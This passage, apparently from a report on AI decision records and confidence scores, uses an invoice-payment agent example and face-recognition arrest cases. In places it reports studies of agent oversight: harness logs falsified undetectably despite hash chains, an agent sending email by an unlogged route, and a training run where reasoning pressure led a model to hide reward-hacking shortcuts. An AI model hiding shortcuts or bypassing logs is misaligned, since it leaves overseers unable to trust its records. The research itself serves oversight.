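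A replay also has to keep the right things fixed. Rerunning the whole Northgate process on day nine would use the rebuilt index, so it wouldn't explain Monday's error. The engineer should first test the model with the same three supplier records it received on Monday, then add Northgate Millwork Inc. to the prompt and change nothing else, to test the effect of the missing record. Both versions need many runs. If the wrong payment occurs in 19 of 20 runs with the original prompt and in none of 20 with the corrected one, the missing record almost certainly made the difference. The corrected prompt could still cause the wrong payment up to 14% of the time, because at that rate 20 runs would all avoid the error by chance about one time in twenty.

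Sometimes the wholesaler only has to prove what the agent sent and received on Monday. A replay on day nine can't prove this, because neither a matching answer nor a different one shows what the model answered on Monday. The wholesaler needs the stored response, or a hash of it and a copy of the response from someone else. In *Advanced Applications of Generative AI in Actuarial Science*, Hatzesberger and Nonneman (2025) had GPT-4o mini extract injury details from 3,000 synthetic insurance claims and stored the raw responses, so that anyone could repeat the later cost calculations without calling the model again.

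Replays can agree with each other even when the record behind them is wrong. In Khatchadourian's study, the log listed Claude's temperature as 0, although the software had never sent a temperature. When the software couldn't find a decision in a model's output, it filled in a default, which was "quarantine" on the data task. The log did not mark these cases, so some of the repeated decisions may have come from the logging software. *DFAH-Bench* (2026), a follow-up study, adds that if a recorder leaves out the same thing every time, two replays can agree perfectly and both be incomplete.

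### What a sufficient record contains

According to *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026), a stranger with only the record of a decision and the items it cites should be able to explain why the decision came out as it did, know the limits of what it settled, work through it again (or see why that is impossible), and challenge it. The record must also be true. Brandes derives ten questions from these four uses by a removal test, under which a question belongs on the list if leaving it unanswered would make at least one use impossible. The table applies the questions to the Northgate payment.

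| Question | Needed to | Answer for the Northgate payment |
|---|---|---|
| What was asserted, and by whom? | Explain, repeat, challenge | The agent asserted that invoice 7731 came from supplier S-2093 |
| Why was it not already settled? | Explain, limit | None of the three records found had exactly the name on the bill |
| On what material? | Explain, repeat, challenge | The PDF, three supplier records and the match score |
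| Who or what decided? | Explain, challenge | The named approver, on the agent's proposal |
| Under which rule, applied how? | Explain, repeat, challenge | Rule set 9: the score of 0.93 passed the 0.90 threshold; the amount required approval |
| What resulted, and with what scope? | All four | Permission for one payment of $18,400 |
| What does the decision not establish? | Limit | That the bank account belongs to whoever sent the bill |
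| What must stay true? | Limit, challenge | The supplier's bank details do not change before payment |
| Can someone repeat it? | Repeat | The score and rules, yes; the model's response, perhaps; the approver's judgment, no |
| On what grounds and where can someone challenge it? | Challenge | Wrong payee or amount; the accounts manager, at a stated address |

Brandes then distinguishes four properties that people tend to confuse. Conformance means that the record has the right form, for example that the required fields are filled in and the dates are in a possible order. Software can check this. Adequacy means that the answers are specific enough to use, which a reader has to judge. "Contact the responsible department" fills the last field in the table but doesn't help Northgate's accountant. Fidelity means that the record is true, which nobody can establish from the record alone. Merits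 concern whether the decision was right. A sufficient record may describe a wrong decision, but it lets a reviewer find the mistake.

A record's fidelity depends partly on when it was written. US courts judge a public agency's decision on the grounds it gave at the time and distrust reasons it gives later. Brandes applies the same idea to records. If the approver writes on day nine that the supplier "looked familiar", this may be honest, but a reader can't tell it from an excuse. One of Brandes's automatic checks therefore flags any record created more than 24 hours after the decision.

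### What an automatic check misses

Companies often check records against a schema, a machine-readable template that specifies which fields a record must have and what type of value goes in each. Brandes tested an earlier schema of his own by writing three synthetic records and making 164 copies, each with one defect. Schema validation rejected all 51 copies that lacked a required section but accepted the other 113, which had empty answers, missing specialist fields, or parts that contradicted one another. Three further checks caught all 113, but Brandes wrote both the checks and the defects, so that result was guaranteed. The test also can't be used to estimate what share of real defects schema validation would catch, because Brandes chose how many defects of each kind to include.

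Brandes also emptied a record as far as the schema allowed. All 19 fields that should have answered the ten questions were blank, and the record still passed validation. This one example is enough to show that an organisation could truthfully report that "100% of decision records validated" even if the records contained no explanation of the decisions.

Stricter checks have limits too. Brandes rewrote one record so that a split vote among reviewers became unanimous, and the altered record passed all four automatic checks. Only a comparison with the voting system's log would expose the change. Another record accurately described a wrong decision. The system had applied a rule to a change made before a clinical trial began, although the rule covered only changes made afterward. That record also passed, but a person who read the rule and compared the dates could find the error.

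Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, an online service that removes a post or restricts an account must give the user a statement of reasons. Online platforms also submit these statements to a public database, which is a large collection of real records. Brandes compared the database's format with the ten questions. The format has good fields for who decided, on what material, under which rule and with what result, but only partial fields for what was asserted and what the decision does not establish. It has no fields for why the matter was unsettled, what the restriction depends on, whether anyone could repeat the decision, or how to challenge it.

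Platforms might cover those points in free text, so Brandes looked at 25 statements from 25 platforms. Only two touched on any of the four missing questions. In 18, no free text explained why the item broke the rule, although the format has a field for that. Some platforms filled in required fields without giving the information requested. One entered "VIDE", French for "empty", in the field for the facts. Another admitted that it didn't know the date of the content and had entered the date of the decision so that the upload would work.

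This evidence is thin. The database lists more than 4.7 billion statements, but the sample has only 25, and 23 of those came from a single day. A language model graded them and Brandes checked its grades, but no independent person repeated the work. The count of 18 rises to 24 under a stricter reading of what counts as an explanation. The database also differs from the notices that users receive, which by law must explain how to appeal. Brandes wrote the ten questions with his own format in mind, and nobody has yet tested whether people review decisions better with records that answer them.

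### Why an untampered log may be incomplete

A common way to protect a log is a hash chain, in which each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so changing an old entry creates a mismatch. Someone outside the organisation has to hold a recent hash, because otherwise whoever controls the log could rebuild the whole chain undetected. A hash chain doesn't help detect events that were never logged.

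*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example in which a firm claims that a person approves every email with an attachment that its agent sends to outsiders. The agent's signed log passes every check and lists three such emails for March, but the mail server shows four. The agent may have sent the fourth by an unlogged route, the log may have dropped the entry, or an employee may have sent the email from the same account.

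The paper gives a short proof that no amount of signing can solve this. If an agent sends an unapproved email and never logs it, the log is the same as if the agent had sent only the approved emails, so nobody can confirm the firm's claim from the log alone. But a single email without an approval is enough to disprove the claim, provided that the approval records are complete. If a necessary record is missing, Zhao and colleagues want the auditor to call the claim undecidable and name the missing record.

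Their remedy is a second record, written by a system the agent doesn't control. The wholesaler's bank statement already provides one for payments. Comparing it with the agent's log would reveal payments missing from the log and logged payments that the bank never made. Approvals also need an independent record. A click in the agent's own interface is weaker evidence than an approval that a separate system stores with the exact account number and amount.

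Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested a second record on software agents. Such an agent is run by a program called a harness, which passes messages between the model and its tools and also writes the log. The researchers made one harness falsify its log as it ran, by omitting the model's reply in 14 runs and inventing a sentence in another 14. The harness's hash chain verified correctly in all 28 runs. They also found gaps they had not introduced. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, rejects any model reply that contains several tool calls and records neither the reply nor the rejection. This or a similar omission affected 19 of 28 runs in one set. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the framework.

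Careful reading did not reliably reveal tampering. The researchers altered one item in each of 115 logs and mixed the altered logs with the originals. Panels of three people flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the originals. One language model flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals, while another flagged 85% and 42%. The models also overrated their evidence by counting the agent's own words as independent support.

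A separate ledger of everything that passed between harness and model did far better. In a test with rules fixed beforehand, comparing the ledger with the harness's log exposed 64 of 66 alterations, with no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. The model provider's copies of all 708 calls matched the ledger exactly, which is about the strongest proof possible of what a system sent and received. However, the tasks were all short coding jobs, and the ledger depends on an honest operator unless the provider keeps such copies.

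### When people change the record

People also have reasons to alter records. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 professionals who build, manage or use algorithmic systems, and 23 said that employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One described colleagues making mass changes to data to meet performance targets, then reversing them after the audit. The paper warns that people may also delay entries, describe events favourably or falsify records, but it presents these as possibilities, not findings. However, 58 respondents said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of them called the change positive.

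The researchers recruited respondents online and relied on self-reports, so the survey can't establish how common falsification is. The one account of altered data is still useful because it describes something a snapshot on audit day would miss. A history that keeps every earlier value, with an outside copy of its hashes, would expose the changes and the reversal. It would not expose a value that was false when first entered.

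### Written reasoning as evidence

The record also includes the model's account of its own decision, such as "name and trade match" in the Northgate case. Reasoning models may write several pages before they answer. They generate those pages in the same way as the answer, as output rather than as a log of what caused the decision. Training can also change what a model writes about its behaviour without improving the behaviour.

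During training, a model sometimes takes a shortcut that earns a good score without solving the task properly. To estimate what happens when training also puts pressure on a model's written reasoning, Google analysed an existing small training run with such pressure. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

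Someone monitoring only the reasoning would have seen apparent improvement while the behaviour got worse. In a similar run where the training process could not see the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often throughout. This suggests that the model mentioned them less in the affected run because the training process could see its reasoning. The affected run was not part of any released model, and the figures don't measure how often a commercial agent's reasoning misleads. But when a model's reasoning doesn't mention a shortcut, that is poor evidence that the model didn't take one. Even at the start of the affected run, the reasoning left out about one shortcut in nine.

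The agent's written reasons can still help the engineer decide what to test. If the agent cites a "trade match", the engineer can change the repair firm's trade in the stored prompt from millwork to plumbing and run each version 20 times. If the agent pays the repair firm just as often in both, the trade probably had little effect on its choice.

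## How do a match score, a probability and confidence differ?

The Northgate payment went through on a match score of 0.93, which measures only how similar the invoice is to the repair firm's record. The wholesaler would rather know the probability that the repair firm sent the invoice. Confidence depends on that probability and on how good the evidence for it is in this kind of case, such as an invoice from a supplier whose record closely resembles another's.

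Research papers and products use the word "confidence" for all three. *Stating Comparison Score Uncertainty and Verification Decision Confidence Towards Transparent Face Recognition* (Huber, Terhörst and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes between a score for how alike two faces are, the uncertainty of that score, and how sure one can be of the resulting decision. However, the confidence figure it proposes is not a probability.

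### From a score to a probability

The wholesaler can turn scores into probabilities if it knows which past matches were right. Suppose an analyst checks 10,000 matches that the agent proposed over two months. The figures below are invented.

| Proposed matches | Right supplier | Wrong supplier | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 9,500 | 500 | 95% |
| Score of 0.90 or more | 9,300 | 94 | 99% |
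| Score of 0.95 or more | 8,500 | 14 | 99.8% |
| Score from 0.92 to 0.94 | 380 | 40 | 90% |
| Score from 0.92 to 0.94, with a near-identical name in the file | 9 | 21 | 30% |

About 99% of the matches above the threshold were right, but most of those scored 0.95 or more. Among matches that scored close to Northgate's 0.93, 90% were right.

Bayes' rule gives the same 90% and shows where it comes from. It needs the share of right matches that score in this range (380 of 9,500, or 4%), the share of wrong matches that do (40 of 500, or 8%), and the base rate, which is the share of matches that are right before anyone looks at the score (95%). The probability that a match in this range is right is then

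(0.04 × 0.95) / (0.04 × 0.95 + 0.08 × 0.05) = 0.038 / 0.042, or about 90%.

In this example, a score of 0.93 is slight evidence against a match, because wrong matches are twice as likely as right ones to get that score. The probability that the match is right is still high only because few of the agent's proposals are wrong. If half of them were wrong, the same score would mean a 33% chance that the match is right.

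The table's last row is closest to Northgate, and it gives 30%. That figure is based on only 30 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from 17% to 48%. Even that range applies only if the search step could find the right supplier. Northgate Millwork Inc. was missing from the index that Monday, so there was no chance that any of the three records found was right. Checking that the index was complete would have revealed this, but no history of scores would have.

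### Why a threshold is a policy choice

The false match rate is the share of wrong pairs that the system accepts, and the false non-match rate is the share of right pairs that it rejects. At a threshold of 0.90, the wholesaler's system accepts 94 of the 500 wrong pairs (19%) and rejects 200 of the 9,500 right ones (2%). At 0.95, it accepts 3% of the wrong pairs and rejects 11% of the right ones.

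Raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.95 would therefore stop 80 wrong payments and hold up 800 correct ones. The right choice depends on how much a late payment costs compared with a misdirected one, and how hard it is to recover the money. A manager has to make that choice, using the two error rates the analyst can supply. *Comparison Scores*, documentation from the biometric software maker Aware, describes the same choice as one between security and convenience. It gives 1 in 10,000 as a typical false match rate for checking one face against one claimed identity.

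Error rates also depend on the data. In *PIC-Score*, Neto, Sequeira and colleagues (2022) tested five face-recognition systems at thresholds that accepted 1 in 1,000 pairs of images of different people. FaceNet missed 0.8% of the pairs showing the same person in a collection of news photographs. In a harder collection, with many poor images and very young faces, it missed 71%.

False match rates also vary between demographic groups. In 2019 the US standards agency, NIST, published an evaluation of 189 face-recognition algorithms. The rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10, and sometimes by a factor of more than 100. The best algorithms have improved since then, but a single published rate can still hide large differences between groups.

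### What happens when the database grows

Comparing one face with a whole database gives the system many more chances to be wrong. Suppose a system has a false match rate of one in a million and finds the right person 95% of the time when that person is in the database. If there is an even chance that the person is in it, each search returns on average 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 right candidates, whatever the size of the database, and one wrong candidate for every million faces searched.

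| Faces searched | Right candidates per search | Wrong candidates per search | Share of candidates that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.475 | 0.01 | 98% |
| 1 million | 0.475 | 1 | 32% |
| 38.5 million | 0.475 | 38.5 | 1.2% |

The algorithm and the threshold are the same in every row. If an operator moves from a small database to a large one without changing the threshold, the candidates go from almost always right to mostly wrong. A stricter threshold would remove many wrong candidates, but it would also miss more of the right people.

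The chance that the person is in the database matters as much as the database's size. Suppose a casino compares every visitor with a list of 10,000 banned people, and one visitor in 1,000 is on the list. For every 100,000 visitors, the system returns on average 95 right candidates and 1,000 wrong ones, so only about 9% of alerts are right. In 2023 a casino's face-recognition system in Reno, Nevada, flagged Jason Killinger as a possible match to a banned visitor. According to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, a local newspaper suggested that the software gave the match "100 percent certainty". Police arrested Killinger even though he was carrying a driver's licence with his photograph and a different name.

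People can easily make this mistake even with a carefully designed score. Aware defines its score as the negative base-10 logarithm of the false match rate, so a score of 6 means that one in a million pairs of faces from different people would score that high. Its documentation estimates the chance that an accepted match is false by dividing the size of the database by 10 to the power of the score. With 10,000 faces and a score of 6, that gives 1%. In the casino example, however, 91% of the alerts would be wrong, because the formula estimates how often a search turns up a lookalike but doesn't account for how often it turns up the right person.

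CSIS's *How Does Facial Recognition Work?*, a guide from a Washington think tank, links this kind of over-reading to the "prosecutor's fallacy", which is to treat the chance that an innocent person would match as the chance that a person who matches is innocent. Aware's formula also has a smaller problem. With a million faces and a score of 6, it gives 1, which the documentation describes as a probability of 100%. The 1 is actually the average number of false matches per search, and the chance of at least one is about 63%.

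Aware supplies a second score for searches, which is the ordinary score minus the logarithm of the database size. In a database of a million faces, a comparison that scores 8 on the ordinary scale scores about 2 on this one. A decision record that contains only "score: 8" is therefore hard to interpret, because the reader needs to know which scale was used and how many faces the system searched.

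### An early probability score for faces

Neto and colleagues proposed a method that replaces the similarity score with a probability. They run pairs of photographs known to show the same person, and pairs known to show different people, through a face-recognition system. They fit one smooth curve, *g*, to the scores of the same-person pairs and another, *f*, to the scores of the different-person pairs. For a new pair with score *s*, the method takes *g*(*s*) / (*g*(*s*) + *f*(*s*)) as the probability that both photographs show the same person. This is Bayes' rule with a base rate of 50%, but an operator can set a different base rate for a particular use, such as border control.

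The researchers tested the method with five face-recognition systems on four collections of photographs. They grouped the comparisons by the probability the method gave, then measured the gap between each group's probability and the share of its comparisons that were right. The average gap was between 0.06 and 2.9 percentage points. For a simpler measure of confidence, the distance between the score and the threshold, the average gap was between 17 and 44 percentage points.

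Another problem with using the distance from the threshold to measure confidence is that it changes when the threshold moves. By that measure, the Northgate match has a confidence of 0.03. If the manager moved the threshold to 0.92, its confidence would fall to 0.01, even though the invoice and the supplier file would be the same.

Huber and colleagues run each photograph through the face-recognition model 100 times, switching off random parts of the network each time, to see how much the model's description of the face varies. Their confidence figure is high when the description is stable and the match score is far from the threshold. This can help to pick out doubtful comparisons, but a figure of 0.9 does not mean that nine in ten such decisions are right. When Neto and colleagues tested a version of it on one system, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was only 0.9 to 4.4 points,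 but in the worst group on each collection it was 49 to 91 points.

Their own method also had large errors on some collections. Its worst gap on each collection ranged from 4 to 55 points. The largest gaps were mostly on easy collections, where few comparisons fall in the uncertain middle range. They trained and tested the method on different people from the same collections, so the results don't show that the probabilities would be accurate for dim security footage. An organisation using the method would have to fit the curves to its own kind of images and use its own base rate. For a search, it would also have to account for the size of the database.

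Combining several photographs of the same person by multiplying their likelihoods usually made the method's probabilities more accurate. With five reference photographs instead of one, FaceNet's average gap on the hardest collection fell from 2.9 points to 0.4. But multiplication is valid only if the comparisons are independent. Five frames from one badly placed camera share the same shadows, so treating them as independent evidence would make the probability much too extreme.

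### A "93% match"

In November 2023 a man at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, tried to persuade a girl under 12 to leave with him. A sergeant at the local sheriff's office ran a face-recognition search on images of him. The investigating officer wrote in his notes that the search had "revealed a 93% match on facial features" to Robert Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away. The same figure appeared in the application for an arrest warrant. Police arrested Dillon in August 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges more than two months later.

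Dillon is suing the police with the help of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) explains that the score measures how similar two mathematical descriptions of faces are, and that a score of 93% does not mean a 93% chance that the faces belong to the same person. Press reports of the case show how easily the terms get mixed up. Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026) calls the figure "93 percent confidence", while Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* calls it a "93 percent similarity score".

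The police had access to FACES, a database of more than 38.5 million images in 2022. Nobody has published the false match rate at the settings they used, so the 1.2% in the table above is not an estimate for this case, but it shows why a high score from a database of that size can be weak evidence. The complaint adds that if the real suspect is not in the database, every candidate is wrong. It also alleges that the sergeant did not tell the officer how many candidates the search had returned or what they scored. If ten other men had scored 92%, the officer would have had little reason to single out Dillon.

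Other evidence made Dillon a less likely suspect. The restaurant's manager described the man as a regular customer, and licence plate readers had not recorded Dillon's vehicles in the county on the day of the incident, the day before or the day after. According to the complaint, the officer knew both facts and left them out of the warrant application.

The manager picked Dillon out of six photographs and wrote that she was "100%" sure, which gave the officer what looked like a second piece of evidence. But the software had selected Dillon because he resembled the man in the footage, so a witness was likely to pick him whether or not he was guilty. Suppose a witness picks the culprit 80% of the time. If an innocent suspect looks no more like the culprit than the other five men do, the witness picks him one time in six, and being picked raises the odds of guilt about fivefold. If the innocent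 suspect is a lookalike whom the witness would pick 70% of the time, being picked barely changes those odds. According to the complaint, there have been 15 known wrongful arrests after face matches in the United States, and more than half involved a witness picking the wrong person from photographs.

A more recent case suggests that how police use a match can matter more than the match itself. In July 2025, US marshals arrested Angela Lipps in Tennessee for bank thefts in North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited. Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* reports that Fargo police had relied on a facial recognition match from Clearview AI. Lipps spent more than five months in jail before prosecutors dismissed the charges. According to her lawsuit, as reported in Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*,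 police in neighbouring West Fargo saw the same match and did not seek charges because no other evidence supported it.

Courts have begun to make the same distinction. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a suit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police had arrested for cheque fraud after a face match. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports the judge's view that the US Constitution forbids an arrest based only on an AI's uncorroborated conclusion. The ruling does not settle whether the detective is liable.

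### Names on a sanctions list

Two identical names get the highest possible score on most measures of name similarity, but the match can be very weak evidence that they belong to the same person. In 2011 a car dealer in California ran a credit check on Sergio Ramirez. The report, from the credit bureau TransUnion, included an alert that his name matched one on the US government's list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other people with whom Americans may not do business. The dealer refused to sell him the car.

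In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the US Supreme Court noted that TransUnion's product compared only first and last names. The lawsuit covered 8,185 people with such alerts in their files, and TransUnion had sent reports on 1,853 of them to businesses. The Court ruled that only those 1,853 had suffered harm that let them sue over the inaccurate alerts.

Even a perfect name match can be weak evidence that two records refer to the same person. Suppose 50 innocent people share a name with one person on the list, and all 51 apply for credit equally often. An alert based on the name is then right one time in 51, or about 2%. Suppose the software also requires the same date of birth. Adults' birthdays are spread over roughly 18,000 possible dates, so the chance that any of the 50 shares the listed person's date is about 0.3%, and alerts would be right more than 99% of the time. The improvement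 comes entirely from adding an independent fact. Comparing the names more strictly would not help, because they are already identical. The wholesaler could have used the tax number on Northgate's invoice in the same way.

### Match scores for job candidates

Eightfold, which sells recruitment software, gives job candidates a Match Score from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.5. Two applicants sued the company in January 2026, and their complaint, Kistler and Bhaumik's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2026), quotes two descriptions of the score from Eightfold's own publications. In one, the score is the match between a candidate and a job's requirements, which is a kind of similarity. In the other, from an engineer's blog post, it is a "calibrated prediction" that ranks candidates by "likelihood of success", based on tens of millions of past pairings of candidates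 and jobs.

A likelihood of success has to refer to some event, and the complaint quotes marketing material that gives interviews, offers and hires as examples of the outcomes in the training data. If the score predicts those outcomes, it estimates how recruiters will treat a candidate, which may differ from how well the candidate would do the job. An employer would also need to know how often candidates with a given score had the predicted outcome, and for what sort of job. Suppose a candidate with a score of 4.5 is ten times as likely to be hired as the average applicant. That is a 5% chance if 200 people apply for one post, but 50% if only 20 do.

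The lawsuit is mainly about disclosure and does not depend on the score being inaccurate. The applicants argue that Eightfold produces consumer reports, a legal category that includes credit reports, and so must let people see and correct their reports. Eightfold's spokesperson denied the allegations. The company said it uses only information from candidates and employers and does not scrape social media (Jacobs, *Lawsuit targets AI hiring systems used by Microsoft and Salesforce*).

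The case has since moved from a California court to a federal one, according to Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026). In April 2026 Eightfold asked the court to dismiss it. The company argues that it makes software for employers' internal use and is not a consumer reporting agency, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026), a law firm's review from around September, still describes the legal theory as untested.

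### Scores from search and document-reading software

The wholesaler's invoice agent produces scores at other steps too, and they don't all mean the same thing. Many search tools turn each text into a long list of numbers and measure how closely two lists point in the same direction. This measure, cosine similarity, runs from −1 to 1. According to Microsoft's documentation, Azure AI Search converts it to a displayed score of 1 divided by (2 minus the cosine similarity). A cosine similarity of 0 therefore becomes a score of 0.5, and 0.8 becomes 0.83. The conversion keeps the results in the same order, but a score of 0.5 doesn't mean that the result has an even chance of being relevant.

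Software that reads documents may give a score that is closer to a probability. Microsoft's documentation for Document Intelligence describes the confidence value for an extracted field as an estimated probability, so fields that score 0.95 should be right about 19 times in 20. The wholesaler can test this by checking a few hundred fields from its own invoices that scored about 0.95, preferably with clean PDFs and blurred scans checked separately.

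These figures apply to one field at a time. When the supplier name, the amount and the tax number each have a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all three are right is 86% if the errors are independent, 95% if they always occur together because the same bad scans cause them, and 85% if they never coincide. A payment can still be wrong when every field is read correctly. The software read every detail of Northgate's invoice correctly, so even a perfectly calibrated 99% for each field would not have shown that the money was going to the wrong firm.

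## Can a language model say how likely its answer is to be right?

The wholesaler could ask its agent to state how likely each match is to be right. A language model will readily give a figure, and the figure is usually somewhat informative. But many of the models that researchers tested in 2026 overstated their chances of being right, and some gave much the same figures for right and wrong answers. A deployer can correct overstatement by checking past cases, but if right and wrong answers get much the same figures, it can't use them to spot likely errors.

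### Where an estimate can come from

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities that the model gave to each token in it. Long answers get low products whatever their quality, so researchers often use the geometric mean instead. For three tokens with probabilities of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.95, the product is 0.68 and the geometric mean is 0.88.

Either figure measures how likely the model is to produce this wording after this prompt, which may differ from the chance that the answer is right. If the model could write either "Northgate Millwork Inc." or "Northgate Millwork, Incorporated", it splits the probability between two correct answers. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense, 2026) describes this problem in translation, where a sentence has many good versions. The problem matters less for a supplier number, which has only one correct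 form.

Stated confidence is the figure a model writes when prompted to say how likely its answer is to be right. The model generates this figure like any other text, so it depends on the wording of the prompt and on which numbers the model tends to write.

To measure agreement, the deployer runs the same prompt several times at a temperature above 0 and counts how often the most common answer appears. Agreement measures consistency, but a model can be consistently wrong, for instance when the search step leaves the right supplier out of the prompt. Using models from several companies may not solve this. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested six companies' models on the same 41 questions about invented financial documents and found that they tended to fail on the same ones.

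Any customer can ask a model for a confidence figure or repeat a prompt, but commercial interfaces often don't provide token probabilities. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, a guide to using its models through software written for OpenAI's models, lists the token probability field as always empty. According to a reply to J_Kvt's *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* on Google's developer forum, the Gemini 3 models no longer return token probabilities.

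It is less clear whether OpenAI's models return log probabilities. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) lists OpenAI among the providers that return none, but some customers have obtained them with reasoning switched off. In a forum thread titled *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user reports that they disappear when the request also asks for structured output, the fixed format that an invoice agent would normally need. In another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user got them from GPT-5.4 but not from GPT-5.4-mini. A deployer therefore has to test the exact model and settings it plans to use.

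### Calibration and discrimination

Estimates are calibrated if answers given an 80% probability are right 80% of the time, and the same holds for every other probability. They discriminate if right answers tend to get higher probabilities than wrong ones. Suppose the agent states the probability that each of ten matches is right, and a clerk then checks them all.

| Match | Stated probability | Outcome | Squared error |
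|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | Right | 0.0025 |
| 2 | 0.95 | Right | 0.0025 |
| 3 | 0.95 | Right | 0.0025 |
| 4 | 0.95 | Right | 0.0025 |
| 5 | 0.95 | Wrong | 0.9025 |
| 6 | 0.80 | Right | 0.0400 |
| 7 | 0.80 | Right | 0.0400 |
| 8 | 0.80 | Right | 0.0400 |
| 9 | 0.60 | Wrong | 0.3600 |
| 10 | 0.60 | Wrong | 0.3600 |

Expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts the cases into bins by stated probability and averages the gap in each bin between the share that were right and the average stated probability:

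ECE = Σ (*n*_b / *N*) × |share right in bin b − average stated probability in bin b|

Here *n*_b is the number of cases in bin b and *N* is the total. Each stated confidence value has its own bin. The agent was right in 80% of the cases where it stated 95% confidence, in all of those where it stated 80% and in none of those where it stated 60%. The ECE is therefore 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.255.

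The formula for the Brier score, with *p* for the stated probability and *y* for the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), is:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *y*)²

The squared errors in the table add up to 1.7525, so the score is 0.175. More than half of that comes from match 5, the confident mistake.

Suppose a second agent makes the same ten matches but states 70% every time. Seven of the ten are right, so its ECE is 0. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) uses a similar example to show that perfect calibration doesn't reveal which answers are right. If the clerk has time to check only two matches, checking the two with the first agent's lowest figures will find two errors. The second agent's figures are all the same, so the clerk would have to pick two matches at random and would find 0.6 errors on average.

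AUROC measures this difference. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence figure than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The first agent scores 0.76 and the second 0.5, which is no better than chance. The first agent also has a better (lower) Brier score than the second, which gets 0.21.

Each measure has faults. The ECE depends on how the figures are binned, and sorting the first agent's figures into two bins, above and below 90%, would cut it from 0.255 to 0.135. The Brier score depends on accuracy as well as on the stated figures, so a model can improve it by getting more answers right. Ten cases are far too few for a real test.

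### How well models did in 2026

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 commercial models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, three times each, and asked for a probability with every answer. The questions covered spatial puzzles, exact arithmetic, single words from well-known books, and facts that nobody could work out, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Guessing among the four options and always stating 25% gives a Brier score of 0.1875.

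Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best scores, both 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than guessing, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last with 0.367, behind Google's older 2.5 models. The questions are unlike office work, so the ranking may not hold for tasks such as handling invoices.

Sánchez's test is closer to the wholesaler's work, because the models had to search a folder of documents for their answers. When the folder held only the relevant documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol gave every answer a confidence of at least 90%, with an average of 98.5%, but 83% of its answers were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 was much better calibrated. On answers where it gave a confidence of 90% or more, its confidence averaged 94.5% and it was right 95% of the time.

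Sánchez then added irrelevant documents to the folder. Fable 5 was right on 89% of the answers for which it stated at least 90% confidence, but on only one of the six for which it stated less than 60%. Across all six models, 72% of wrong answers came with a stated confidence of 80% or more. That share falls to about half under a provisional regrading, because the automatic grader had rejected some correct answers over their format. Sánchez works for a company, did the human grading alone and used only 41 questions, but confident errors were common under every scoring method.

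Another problem is that models state their confidence using very few different figures. Merdjanovska and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B to label film reviews as positive or negative and state its confidence. It used only eight values for the whole collection, and more than half of its figures were exactly 95%. This leaves few places to set a threshold. Setting aside the 23.6% of reviews labelled with the lowest confidence gave 97.9% accuracy on the rest, and the next available threshold set aside 39.7%. The researchers found the same pattern on three other classification tasks and with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

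Confidence scores that take only a few values can also distort comparisons between methods. A common test plots the accuracy of the remaining answers against the share set aside, then measures the area under the curve. Joining the points with straight lines gives a method credit for thresholds that don't exist. When Merdjanovska and colleagues compared five methods, agreement among four runs ranked first with straight lines but last with steps.

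Their remedy averages the possible digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. If the model writes "95" but gave the first digit a 70% chance of being 9 and a 30% chance of being 8, and the second an 80% chance of being 5 and a 20% chance of being 0, the average is 87 + 4 = 91%. On the film reviews, this produced at least 630 different values, and the deployer could reach 98% accuracy by setting aside 28.1% of them. However, average ECE over the four tasks hardly changed, and the method needs token probabilities, which many interfaces don't provide.

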